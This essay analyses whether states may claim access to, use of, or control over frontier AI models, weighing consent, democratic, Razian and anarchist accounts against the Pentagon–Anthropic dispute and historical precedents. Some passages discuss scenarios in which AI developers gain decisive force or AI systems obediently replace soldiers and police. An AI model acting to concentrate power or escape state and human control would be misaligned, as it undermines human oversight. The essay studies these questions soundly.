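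Suppose five developers are each about to release a model that finds flaws in software, and hospitals need time to repair their software first. The engineers at each company have an 85 per cent chance of choosing a long enough delay, but a single early release puts the hospitals in danger. If the five companies choose independently, the chance that all of them wait long enough is 0.85 to the fifth power, or about 44 per cent. An official with only a 55 per cent chance of choosing a long enough delay protects the hospitals better, as long as all five companies follow the release date she sets.

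The example supports having a common decision more strongly than it supports letting this official make it. A panel of engineers who were right 85 per cent of the time would choose a better date, and the state could make that date binding. A company that thinks the date is too early can also wait longer, and Raz notes that people who understand such a scheme often have reason to do more than the law requires. But if developers abroad release similar models anyway, the hospitals are in danger whatever the five companies do, and the companies lose most of their reason to obey.

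### Whether being right puts anyone in charge

Stephen Darwall objects to Raz with the example of a financial adviser. The client would do better by following the adviser's instructions, but the adviser has no standing to demand that she follow them or to hold her accountable if she doesn't. The same objection applies to any developer that claims authority because of its expertise. If better judgement were enough, Anthropic's engineers would have authority over the Pentagon about when Claude is likely to fail, but officials who ignore them seem foolish rather than disobedient.

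Raz replies that a person can have a duty to follow directions without anyone having a right to her obedience. Christiano offers a harder case, adapted from Bernard Williams. George, who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he would be worse at it than any other candidate. He slows their weapons production by following their directions. The Nazis seem to have authority over him on Raz's thesis, which is hard to believe. N. P. Adams would add the conditions that an authority be trustworthy and accept responsibility for its power over others.

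Adams's conditions rule out the Nazis, but they leave a thesis that explains little about elections. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the thesis doesn't explain what makes a democratic authority legitimate. The service conception is probably a better guide to when officials deserve deference than to who should hold office. Even when officials deserve deference, complete deference may be too much. *Against Deference to Authority* defends an automatic habit of obeying the state that people can break when they have good reason. That seems sensible for an engineer who notices, while following an order, a failure that the officials missed.

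### Philosophical anarchism

Philosophical anarchists deny that any existing state has the general authority it claims. Robert Paul Wolff argued that people must always act on their own moral judgement, so nobody may do something just because a government commands it. But this seems to rule out keeping promises, which also requires people to set aside their later judgement. Simmons argues more modestly that states lack this authority because few people have consented to it. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets Wolff's view against Raz's. But Raz also denied that people have a general duty to obey the law, even in a just state, and wrote that he would feel insulted if anyone thought only such a duty kept him from murder. Fair play, gratitude and membership may give some citizens other reasons to obey, but these don't cover everyone either.

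A state without general authority could still do much of what states do now. Locke thought that outside political society anyone may punish a wrong, and an anarchist can accept that officials may stop a company from selling a hacking tool to someone who plans to attack a hospital. Such a state could also still influence companies through its spending. Four decades before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Raz pointed out that armed forces were the largest customers of many high-technology industries. He wrote that governments were using their economic power for purposes that had once needed legislation, while legal controls on governments had developed mainly to check their laws and orders.

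A developer that accepts philosophical anarchism still can't simply ignore the state. It has to consider what an order would achieve and whom disobedience would hurt, and the fact that the order is law doesn't settle whether the developer should obey it.

### Testing a single demand

A legitimate state can make an illegitimate demand when the demand goes beyond what gives the state its right to command. A fire officer, for example, may order a family out of a burning house but may not order them to sell it to her brother. The accounts explain this differently, but together they suggest asking whether a demand has a legal basis, whether officials have given reasons others can examine, whether the demand is proportionate to its purpose, and whether the developer can contest it.

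Locke wanted governments to rule by standing laws that people could know in advance, not by improvised decrees. On the democratic account, a legal basis also connects an official's order to the legislature. Locke did allow rulers a "prerogative" to act for the public good without a law, because legislatures are often too slow. That might justify shutting off a model as soon as it starts hacking into banks, but it wouldn't justify keeping the model off for a year in which the legislature had time to act.

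Officials should give reasons for their orders because the people affected otherwise can't tell a legitimate order from an arbitrary one. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* discusses Fabienne Peter's objection to theories on which a decision might be legitimate even though nobody can judge that it is. Security agencies have real secrets, and publishing a flaw in a model could help attackers, but the agencies could still show their evidence to a judge or to legislators with clearances, and publish the general reason for the order. The June order on Anthropic's models came without public specifics.

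The requirement of proportion follows most directly from the natural duty, which supports only what a necessary task requires. An official worried about one hostile buyer should explain why blocking that buyer isn't enough before she cuts off every customer abroad. Penalties should be proportionate too, and a government that can protect its own systems by not buying a product doesn't need to ruin the supplier.

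A hearing gives the developer a chance to correct officials' mistakes. The officials in the worked example were right about the model's failures only 55 per cent of the time, and at a hearing they would learn what the engineers know. In an emergency the hearing can come after the order, provided that it comes soon and whoever conducts it can cancel the order.

A request that a developer can refuse without penalty needs much less justification than an order does. An order can pass all of these tests and still lack authority. For example, none of the four accounts gives a state the right to order a massacre, even if it cites a statute and holds many hearings.

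### What the accounts imply for the four claims

The accounts come closest to agreeing on access claims, at least where officials need to test a model to protect people and the law provides for it. They differ most on use claims. A democrat asks whether the legislature has set the rule, while a follower of Raz asks who is better at judging the particular use. Each claim in the table is an order the developer may not refuse.

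| Account | Access claim | Use claim | Denial claim | Ownership claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Binding if the developer agreed to testing, by contract or by registering under a law that requires it | Both sides must keep to the restrictions they signed | Binding if the developer accepted the country's export laws; weaker if it cannot leave | Needs a willing seller, or a power to expropriate that the founders accepted |
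| Democratic authority | Binding if the legislature requires testing | Binding if the legislature sets the rule and the use leaves citizens equal | Binding on citizens if legislation supports it; foreign customers had no vote | The legislature may decide on it; a minister may not do so alone |
| Natural duty | Strong where an agency must see the model to protect people | Only if just institutions cannot do their work under the restriction | Strong where sales would endanger people | Only if rules and inspections cannot do the job |
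| Service conception | Strong where officials judge the dangers better, or where developers must act together | Officials decide on military need, engineers on the model's failures | Strong where all developers must hold back and most will | Weak, unless officials would make better decisions across the whole business |
| Philosophical anarchism | No general duty; the developer weighs what testing would prevent | No duty to drop a restriction just because the law requires it | Officials may stop sales that would wrong someone | A law permitting the seizure does not by itself justify it |

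## The argument from national security

Officials usually defend their claims on frontier AI by appealing to national security. A state protects people by being stronger than anyone who might attack them, they argue, and it may not stay stronger if private companies hold the most powerful technology. This is close to the natural-duty account, because defence is about as necessary a task as a state has. Written out in steps, the argument is:

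1. A state must keep a monopoly on decisive force, meaning force great enough to defeat the state or make it back down.
2. Frontier AI is decisive force, or soon will be.
3. So the state must control frontier AI.

"Must" could mean that a state will take control whether or not anyone approves, or that the state has a right to do so. "Control" could mean a law against hacking hospitals, a licence requirement for training a model, or the seizure of a company.

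### The monopoly on force

Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined the modern state by its successful claim to a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in the area it rules. This definition leaves open whether it is good for a state to have the monopoly. It also doesn't require the state to own every weapon. Weber wrote that others may use force as far as the state permits, so neither a security guard with a licensed pistol nor a shipyard that builds destroyers for the navy threatens the monopoly. But he also thought that rulers need control of the material means of violence. On his account, modern states formed when monarchs took armies and weapons away from the nobles who had owned them.

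In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gave a reason for wanting such a monopoly. Without a common power to enforce agreements, he argued, everyone has to rely on their own strength, and promises "without the sword" are "but words". When the rival groups are small, a slight advantage is enough to win, which tempts whoever has it to attack. A few developers with unequal models might be in a similar position.

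Hobbes also worried about private power inside a state. *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of his book, lists the diseases that kill states. One is a popular and powerful subject, unless the state has good assurance of his loyalty. Another is a large number of corporations, which Hobbes called "many lesser Common-wealths in the bowels of a greater" and compared to worms in a man's gut. He held that the sovereign has a right to everyone's property, because the sovereign couldn't otherwise defend people. He also thought that subjects may seek protection elsewhere if their state can no longer protect them. A state that became weaker than one of its companies could therefore lose its claim to obedience.

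Anyone who wants a constitutional government has to reject part of his reasoning, because the same list of diseases includes the beliefs that the sovereign is subject to the law and that sovereign power can be divided. On this view, Judge Lin's ruling against the president would be a symptom of disease. Locke objected that this kind of view has people guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. It is easier to accept the more modest premise that the state should be able to overcome any private force, while courts and legislators limit how officials use that power. Anscombe's argument from necessary tasks supports this premise but nothing stronger.

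### Two essays of March 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asked what would follow if the comparison were taken literally. He wrote that international law is fake because nobody can enforce it against a strong state, and that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons. He argued that if AI is going to matter as much as nuclear weapons, a company that builds it and sets its own terms is building a power base that could rival the American military. Thompson granted that current models were not yet that powerful, but if they were heading that way, he saw only two outcomes. Either Anthropic would accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the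 president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson also liked the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey's appeal to elected control of the military, but he called his own, separate point "more basic and brutal". He argued that the United States would not tolerate an independent power structure, whatever anyone believed about democracy.

The economics writer Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, agreed with Thompson and supplied the premise about force. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* argues that if a private militia can defeat a state, the state can no longer make laws, keep people safe or do what voters want, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. People in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, so a company that insists on full control of it is in effect asking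 to own one. Smith imagined that the winner of the AI race could become emperor of the Earth, or that several winners could become warlords, with elected governments surviving as relics. He saw only two options for developers, trying to overthrow the nation-state or submitting to its monopoly on force, and recommended that they submit.

For now, companies do seem to have a third option besides overthrowing the state or doing everything officials ask. They can pay their taxes, obey the law and turn down a contract. One of Smith's examples also supports licensing better than seizure. He wrote that private citizens can't own a tank with a working gun, but American federal law allows it if the owner registers the gun. The state stays superior because it knows who has the weapon and is much stronger than they are.

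### What states will do and what they may do

Thompson's essay is mainly a forecast. Interviewed on TBPN, a technology talk show, he said it was "not a normative article" and that he regretted not saying so in the essay. He had used "intolerable" to mean intolerable to those with power. The podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) objects that Thompson nevertheless slips from describing how powerful actors behave into telling others to accept it. This objection is fair for the essay's last pages, where Thompson writes that might still makes right and that Anthropic needs to align itself with that reality, but less so for Thompson's main point, which could be true even if the government's behaviour was indefensible.

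A forecast can give a developer a good reason to act without giving it a duty. A shopkeeper who knows that the local gang burns down shops that don't pay has an excellent reason to pay or move, but she doesn't owe the gang anything. Likewise, managers who expect officials to seize their company should plan for it, and their staff and investors could reasonably complain if they didn't. But the government's ability to take the company doesn't show that it has even a liberty, in Hohfeld's sense, to do so, let alone that the managers would wrong anyone by resisting in court.

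Wiblin also doubts that fear of private superweapons explains what happened to Anthropic. A government with that fear would worry about every developer, he argues, and looser contract terms with OpenAI would not reassure it. It would ask Congress for new powers, try to stop designs leaking to China, and avoid alienating the researchers it needed. Instead, the American government punished one company over a contract. This is good evidence about officials' motives in that dispute, but it doesn't weaken the general argument, which a government with better motives could still make.

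Smith does offer a justification, but whether it holds depends on the kind of state making the claim. He writes that no nation-state, "a republic, a democracy, or otherwise", can be expected to let private god-emperors emerge. This is a plausible forecast, but as a justification it would entitle a dictatorship to its developers' models on the same terms as a democracy, even if the dictatorship meant to use them against its own people. Most people want their state to be the strongest force around because of what it does with its strength. The premise about force therefore can't establish that a state is legitimate, only what an already legitimate state may need.

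Frontier AI could also change the state's monopoly on force. Weber pointed out that rulers depend on staff, who obey because of pay, honour and a belief in the ruler's right to rule. Staff sometimes refuse, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of the East German border guards who did not shoot when crowds came to the Berlin Wall in 1989. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, he expects AI systems to replace nearly all soldiers, police and officials within twenty years. If those systems obey every order, a government will be able to use force without persuading anyone to carry it out. Neither Weber nor Hobbes described such a monopoly, and their reasons for accepting the older kind don't automatically apply to it.

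### A weapon or something like electricity

M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, thinks the nuclear comparison fails because a nuclear weapon exists to destroy, or perhaps to deter, whereas AI has many good uses. Patel compares AI to industrialisation, which also produced terrible weapons, including chemical and eventually nuclear ones. Free societies banned or regulated particular uses without giving the government the right to requisition any factory it liked.

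A general-purpose technology can still harm states. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in an interview with the Carnegie Council, also likens AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, but he adds that nations rose and fell according to how fast they industrialised. A government has a legitimate interest in a technology that could determine which countries are powerful in thirty years, but that interest is a reason to want a strong industry, not a reason to own it.

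In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, Derek Thompson (2026) asked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, why a private company may build AI for profit if AI is like a nuclear weapon, since American law doesn't let private companies build nuclear weapons. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide what may come out of it. Thompson wasn't satisfied, because developers use the nuclear comparison to argue for export controls and international agreements but drop it when it implies that they shouldn't own the technology.

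Clark's factory analogy helps his company less than he may have intended. No government would let a private factory make nuclear weapons alongside thousands of other products. It would insist on removing that production line before letting the factory operate. Clark says that Anthropic has done something similar by testing its models for nuclear knowledge with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after American warheads, and using the results to keep that knowledge out of what it releases. If that works, the comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker for the remaining products. If it doesn't work reliably, the government has a good case for keeping the factory under close inspection.

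At present the second premise is most convincing for cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) treats frontier AI as a tool for both attack and defence in cyber security. A company that turned a model like Anthropic's Mythos on its own country could do enormous damage, but it is less clear whether it could defeat a state. Shutting down a power grid may kill people, but it doesn't give the attacker control of a city. Each flaw also stops being useful to an attacker once somebody repairs it, and unlike a nuclear bomb, the model can help with defence by helping to repair the flaws it finds.

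The premise includes the words "or soon will be", however, and AI is improving very quickly. A government may act on a forecast, because waiting until a company could defeat it would be too late. But the forecast supports some measures better than others. Testing models, requiring developers to guard against theft and finding out how much computing power they have would show officials whether the danger is growing, and these measures are easy to reverse. Seizing a company because of what its models might do in three years is hard to reverse if the forecast is wrong.

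### Controlling uses, models or companies

Suppose officials want to protect people from the imagined company's model, which finds flaws in hospital software. They could punish anyone who uses it to break into a hospital's computers, restrict the model itself, or take control of the company.

Patel favours the first of these, with bans on destructive acts that would also be unacceptable if a human committed them. This works when the law can deter people or catch them before they do too much harm. A murder charge would come too late in Smith's most troubling example, in which a rejected teenager gets an AI agent to design a lethal virus and order it from a laboratory. Where one misuse could kill millions, the state has a reason to control what models can do and who can use the dangerous abilities. Smith notes that we let people own cars, which can also kill crowds, because the economy would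 suffer so badly without them. The same consideration counts against restricting access to an entire general-purpose model when developers could remove or restrict one ability.

Government control of the company needs a stronger premise, roughly that whoever owns the model could dominate everyone else. Patel agrees that a company with an insurmountable lead that might take over the world should not stay private. He disagrees with Thompson mainly because he expects many competing developers, and in March the Pentagon could still turn to half a dozen of Anthropic's rivals. Yet even a runaway lead wouldn't show that the present government should have sole possession of the model, because that would create another unchecked power, which is the danger the argument is meant to prevent. Patel thinks nobody is qualified to oversee the development of superintelligence, including the White House and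 the Pentagon.

None of this gives much support to the use claim on Anthropic. The monopoly argument concerns private bodies that could use force against the state or without its permission. Anthropic's two limits only withheld help with two activities and didn't allow the company to use force on anyone. An army is no weaker than it was before if a supplier declines to sell it one kind of weapon.

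Dependence complicates this, because once an army can't fight without a model, the supplier can coerce the government by threatening to withdraw it. Patel opposed the designation of Anthropic, but says that as defence secretary he would probably have turned down its terms. He compares them to terms that would let a satellite company cut off service during a war it considered unauthorised. His remedy is to buy from another supplier. A government could also insist on a copy of the model that the supplier can't switch off. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon already had such a copy of Claude.

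### Whether any state could keep frontier AI to itself

Even if a state has a right to exclusive control of a model, it may be unable to get it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, notes that weights can spread around the world within hours. He also wrote in March that open-weight models had reached the performance of the best commercial ones, but this was an overstatement, as the strongest open-weight models, mostly Chinese, were still some months behind in late 2026.

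A lead of a few months can be useful. Suppose the imagined company's model has found 1,000 flaws in hospital software, and the hospitals can repair 50 a week, so they need twenty weeks to repair them all. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears after twenty-six weeks, withholding the company's model until then gives the hospitals time to finish. If it appears after ten weeks, 500 flaws remain for anyone to exploit. The delay helps in both cases, but it doesn't give the state a monopoly in either. National security can therefore justify a temporary restriction with a definite purpose more easily than a permanent one, and officials should be able to say how they will use the time.

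American law also doesn't bind a laboratory in Hangzhou. Many researchers propose controlling computer chips instead, because chips are physical and come from few factories. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found several that treat advanced chips as the counterpart of the uranium and plutonium in bombs. The works she reviewed also identify limits to the comparison, since chips aren't radioactive and are harder to detect, and nothing in nuclear history resembles publishing a trained model. Chip controls can slow the training of new models, but they do much less to restrict a model that people have already downloaded.

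Cost is another obstacle to a state keeping frontier AI for itself. On TBPN, Ben Thompson recalled that Robert Noyce, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, was willing to sell chips to the government but not to design them for it, because designing chips cost so much that Intel needed the largest possible market. AI is a more extreme case, since Thompson put the industry's capital spending at close to a trillion dollars a year, which only sales to everyone could sustain. A state that kept the technology for itself would have to pay those costs from taxes or accept slower progress than its rivals. Thompson wants developers to be subordinate to the state, but he doesn't want the state to be the only one with AI. In his essay, he defends open models on the ground that the best defence against AI will be more AI.

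Open weights can also make the state less dependent on developers. Grogan points out that a government with its own copy of a model doesn't need to worry about a vendor's policies, finances or staff. Patel estimates that using an open model to monitor all of America's 100 million surveillance cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, assuming one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the small units in which models process data) per frame and ten cents per million tokens. He expects the cost to fall tenfold each year. A government that wanted to do this wouldn't need Anthropic's permission or its best model. This makes developers' limits a less reliable safeguard against surveillance. It also weakens the argument that the government must override those limits, except for tasks where being a few months ahead matters, such as finding flaws before an enemy does.

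### Atomic energy

The American government built the first atomic bombs itself, and Congress kept the technology in state hands after the war. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, only the government could own fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction) or the plants that made it, except for small research facilities. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence, but weapons remained a state monopoly. Both laws also made information about making bombs or fissile material what lawyers call "born secret", meaning that it was restricted from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen who had never seen a government document.

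The first law hurt companies by shutting them out of a new industry for eight years. Scientists couldn't publish freely. Britain, whose physicists had helped to build the bomb, lost access to American work on it. The secrecy rules also applied to journalists. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. Officials dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

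Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They acknowledge that no agency now has the authority to do so, and that courts would presume such a ban unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also explain that physical barriers reinforced nuclear secrecy in a way they would not reinforce AI secrecy. The basic physics was already public in 1945, but most people couldn't get the material or the plants. A stolen bomb design is of little use without plutonium, while stolen weights are a finished product that needs only computers to run.

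Secrecy sometimes worked by itself. Before the American government imposed secrecy, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. But the Allies were lucky that the Germans made this mistake, and Soviet spies later got past the Manhattan Project's security. In Hatz's review, Toby Ord takes this as a warning to anyone who plans to leave safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, since rivals would probably be close behind.

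The state monopoly of 1946 therefore rested on a scarce material with few other uses, in an industry that the government had created. Frontier AI, by contrast, was created by private companies, has millions of customers, and runs on weights that are easy to copy. The licensing system of 1954 is a closer analogy, because reactors, like models, are both useful and dangerous. It lets a company own a reactor but requires the company to show inspectors that the reactor is safe before running it. Applied to AI, such a system would support the access claim and some denial claims without requiring the state to own the developer.

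### Secret inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower. The American patent office shows certain applications to defence agencies, and if an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it may lose the invention and go to prison. Around six thousand orders were in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewals, and some covered inventions private citizens had made without government money.

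An order protects the public at the inventor's expense, so the law lets inventors claim compensation for the damage it causes and for the government's use of their work. Compensation is hard to collect because an inventor has to prove losses on something she was never allowed to sell. Still, under the Act, the state can owe money to the person it restricts even when the restriction is justified, a point the monopoly argument alone leaves out.

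The system works because inventors bring their ideas to a government office before publishing them. Developers seldom do this with their most valuable work. They keep the weights secret and sell access to the model, so officials have no application to examine. A test before release could serve the same purpose if it let officials restrict one dangerous ability before customers depend on it. The June order on Anthropic's models came too late for that because customers were already using them.

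### Encryption

Strong encryption is probably the closest precedent, because it is software. In the early 1990s American law classed it as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. The Arms Export Control Act gave the president the power to require one. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use encryption to hide from American intelligence.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle. As Mark and Scher recount, he argued that the rules kept him from teaching it, presenting it at conferences or publishing it. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is protected speech. The appeals court declined to extend this to object code, the form that only machines use, and the case never produced a binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects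 the algorithms behind an AI model but not its weights. If so, the government has more legal room to stop a developer from publishing weights than it had to stop Bernstein.

It might not work much better in practice. Supporters of another encryption program, PGP, printed its source code in books, which the rules allowed them to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into working software. Foreign companies sold strong encryption while American companies had to sell weakened versions abroad. The Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000.

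Grogan argues that strategic capabilities always end up under government authority, and he cites encryption as an example. He means authority over their national-security uses, and governments did keep their own secret ciphers. But the American government tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners and failed, and now anyone with a phone has it.

The controls on encryption failed because software is easy to copy, many countries had the expertise, and businesses everywhere wanted the product. All of this is also true of AI. The main difference is that one person with an ordinary computer could write an encryption program, while training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips. This gives a state some control over who builds the next model, but little over copies of the last one. States also have stronger reasons to try to control frontier models, which can be used to attack, whereas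 encryption mostly protects its user.

Weakening a product for foreigners can also endanger people at home. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many websites, including the NSA's, to fall back on the weak export-grade encryption keys of the 1990s, which programmers had never removed.

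## The argument from democratic control

The argument from democratic control holds that decisions about force and surveillance belong to officials who answer to voters. Its defenders add that a developer's usage restrictions move some of those decisions to executives whom voters can't remove, so the state's use claim should prevail. Unlike the argument from national security, which a dictatorship could use as easily as a democracy, this argument is available only to governments that voters can remove.

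Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made this argument in an interview in March. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as wanting these decisions to stay "in the hands of the people". Luckey said that anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond the law in choosing whom to work with doesn't believe in democracy and wants a "corporatocracy". His example was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google left it in 2018 after thousands of employees protested. To Luckey, this suggested a world where Silicon Valley executives had more power over foreign policy than the president. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reports that he backed the blacklisting of Anthropic and would have gone further.

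Luckey also argued, more carefully, that even a term as innocent as a ban on targeting civilians requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the supplier has a say in those decisions, it is helping to make military policy. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, treats this as the strongest version of the charge.

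The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made this argument to the D.C. Circuit in a brief supporting the government. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, stresses that Anthropic chose its position. She argues that a company that sells to the armed forces and markets itself as indispensable can't then decide when the country may use its technology in its own defence. She calls this a "private permission structure". Her colleague Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The institute's position is more moderate than Luckey's because it leaves a developer free to stay out of defence work.

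### Declining to sell

Wiblin replies that Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean two different things: that elected leaders make decisions about national security, and that private people must supply their work for any purpose those leaders choose, on the leaders' terms, or face ruin. He argues that democracy requires only the first.

In *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, the economist David Henderson makes a similar reply to the foreign policy scholar Amy Zegart, who had objected that one company, "elected by nobody", was dictating the conditions of national defence. He says Anthropic was only stating its own limits, and the Pentagon was free to find another supplier. He adds that nobody elects army recruits either, yet a young woman who worries about what the army will make her do may decline to join, and if enough people decline, the government can't fight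 its war. Henderson thinks such refusals make the government more accountable, sometimes more effectively than voting does. He illustrates the limits of voting with a joke about the 1964 election, when people warned that a vote for Barry Goldwater would mean bombing North Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson won, and the United States bombed it anyway.

In Hohfeld's terms, Luckey mistakes a developer's liberty to refuse a sale for a power over the army. A developer that won't sell its model for some purpose imposes no new duty on the army, which may still pursue that purpose by other means. Luckey's principle is also too broad. A company might refuse to sell cameras to a foreign police force that tortures prisoners, even though its own government permits the sale. It would be applying a stricter standard than the law requires, but hardly anyone would say that it had usurped the government's control of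 foreign policy.

Wiblin adds that the public seems to be on Anthropic's side. In a YouGov/Economist poll, Americans who favoured letting AI companies limit the military's use of their products outnumbered those who thought the military should decide freely by nearly two to one. That weakens the position of anyone who claims to speak for the public against Anthropic. But a poll can't repeal a law or give a company authority, and Anthropic would have been just as free to decline if the public had disagreed with it. The Argument's *Anthropic and the right to say no* defends that freedom without relying on the merits of Anthropic's two limits. If companies deserve protection only when their limits are correct, officials will decide which limits are correct, and the next company they overrule might be one that refuses to supply drugs for executions. The magazine still accepts well-justified regulation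 that applies to everyone equally.

Luckey's point about interpretation holds despite these replies. A seller that refuses before the sale leaves the buyer free to look elsewhere, but one that keeps judging each use stays involved for as long as the contract lasts. Suppose the imagined company's contract forbids the army to let the model choose targets without a person deciding, and an officer approves forty targets a minute. Someone then has to judge whether she is deciding. If the company may do so during a battle and switch the model off, it has a part in commanding the battle. If a court does so a year later and awards damages, the company has the ordinary contractual right of any supplier. An army has good democratic reasons to reject the first arrangement but much weaker ones to reject the second.

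Anthropic's contract gave it less power over the military than the word "veto" implies. According to Wiblin, the company could not suddenly cut the military off, even if it strongly objected to what the military was doing. He also writes that the government soon accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic.

### When an army has few suppliers

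Henderson's comparison with recruits is weakest on scale. The only company whose model runs on classified networks might have a far greater effect by staying out than one person who doesn't join an army of more than a million. Zegart had complained that the arrangement gave one billionaire an extraordinary say in the nation's defence. OpenAI's and xAI's agreements with the Pentagon ended Anthropic's exclusive position, but eight months later outsiders could not tell whether the military had an adequate replacement for Claude.

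When only one company can supply what an army needs, a company that refuses does decide what the country can do, which is a reason for the state to buy from more companies. Suppose each developer has a one-in-five chance of refusing to support some operation. An army with one supplier then has a 20 per cent chance of going without, while an army with three has a 0.8 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if the companies decide independently. They probably wouldn't, because their engineers know one another and share many worries. Even so, each extra supplier reduces the others' influence without forcing anyone to work on anything.

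O'Neill is right that dependence creates duties, though they mostly concern how a supplier leaves. A surgeon may decline a patient but may not leave halfway through the operation. A developer that has encouraged an army to rely on its model likewise owes the army a clear statement of the model's limits beforehand, reasonable notice, and working software until the army can switch. The developer need not accept new uses, just as a surgeon who must finish removing an appendix need not also remove a healthy kidney. Anthropic had stated its two limits from the start and offered to help with a move to another supplier, while the department wanted different terms.

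### The steel mills

Even where the state needs something that only private owners can supply, it matters which part of the state makes the demand. In 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 9 April. President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), he believed a stoppage would immediately endanger national defence because nearly all weapons contained steel. The mill owners argued that he was making law, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.

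The court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, holding that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority to seize the mills. So an elected president lost to unelected owners in wartime, even though he had a stronger claim of necessity than Hegseth had in 2026. The justices thought that the decision belonged to Congress, which was also elected, not that the owners were better judges of how much steel the army needed. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that Truman could have used the Taft–Hartley Act to send the strikers back to work for eighty days. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, and he preferred not to use it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* that when a president acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb".

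The case doesn't rule out all emergency action. The three dissenters believed that military and economic emergencies justified the seizure. Of the six justices in the majority, only Hugo Black and William Douglas insisted that a president needs specific authority from a statute or the Constitution, according to the encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*. A president may therefore have more freedom where Congress has said nothing.

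In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, filed in support of Anthropic, Hwang and Roland (2026) agree that Congress gave the department substantial power to deal with supply-chain risks, but point out that it also set procedures and conditions for using that power. Officials who ignore those conditions can't justify this by saying that voters chose the president, because voters chose Congress too. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), which filed a brief for 149 former judges, argues that courts should enforce such conditions in the usual way, without an exception for national security.

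Defenders of the use claim can answer that a department that turns down a supplier's terms, unlike Truman, seizes no property. Congress can't vote on every contract clause, so it leaves purchasing to the executive. Thayer adds that military officials answer to the president, who answers to the people. This is a good defence of the department's freedom to stop buying Claude, which the steel case doesn't threaten. The steel case does count against forcing a company to supply a product, or punishing it for refusing, without authority from Congress. An order under the Defense Production Act would have been harder to judge, because the president would have been relying on a law that Congress had passed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that the company may follow its conscience until the Pentagon finds a law that compels it, and should then either obey or accept punishment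 for disobeying.

Thayer's chain of accountability is also weaker than it sounds. A second-term president never faces the voters again, and nobody voted for the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic. This doesn't make Amodei any more accountable to the public, but it means that moving a decision from a company to a department may not bring it much closer to voters. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want voters to get involved more directly. They argue in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) that if the public finds a military use of AI unacceptable, it should press for a law against that use, and that if it dislikes the government dictating terms to suppliers, it should strengthen procurement law. They warn against assuming that either the Pentagon or Anthropic acts in the public's interest.

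### Lawful uses that nobody voted for

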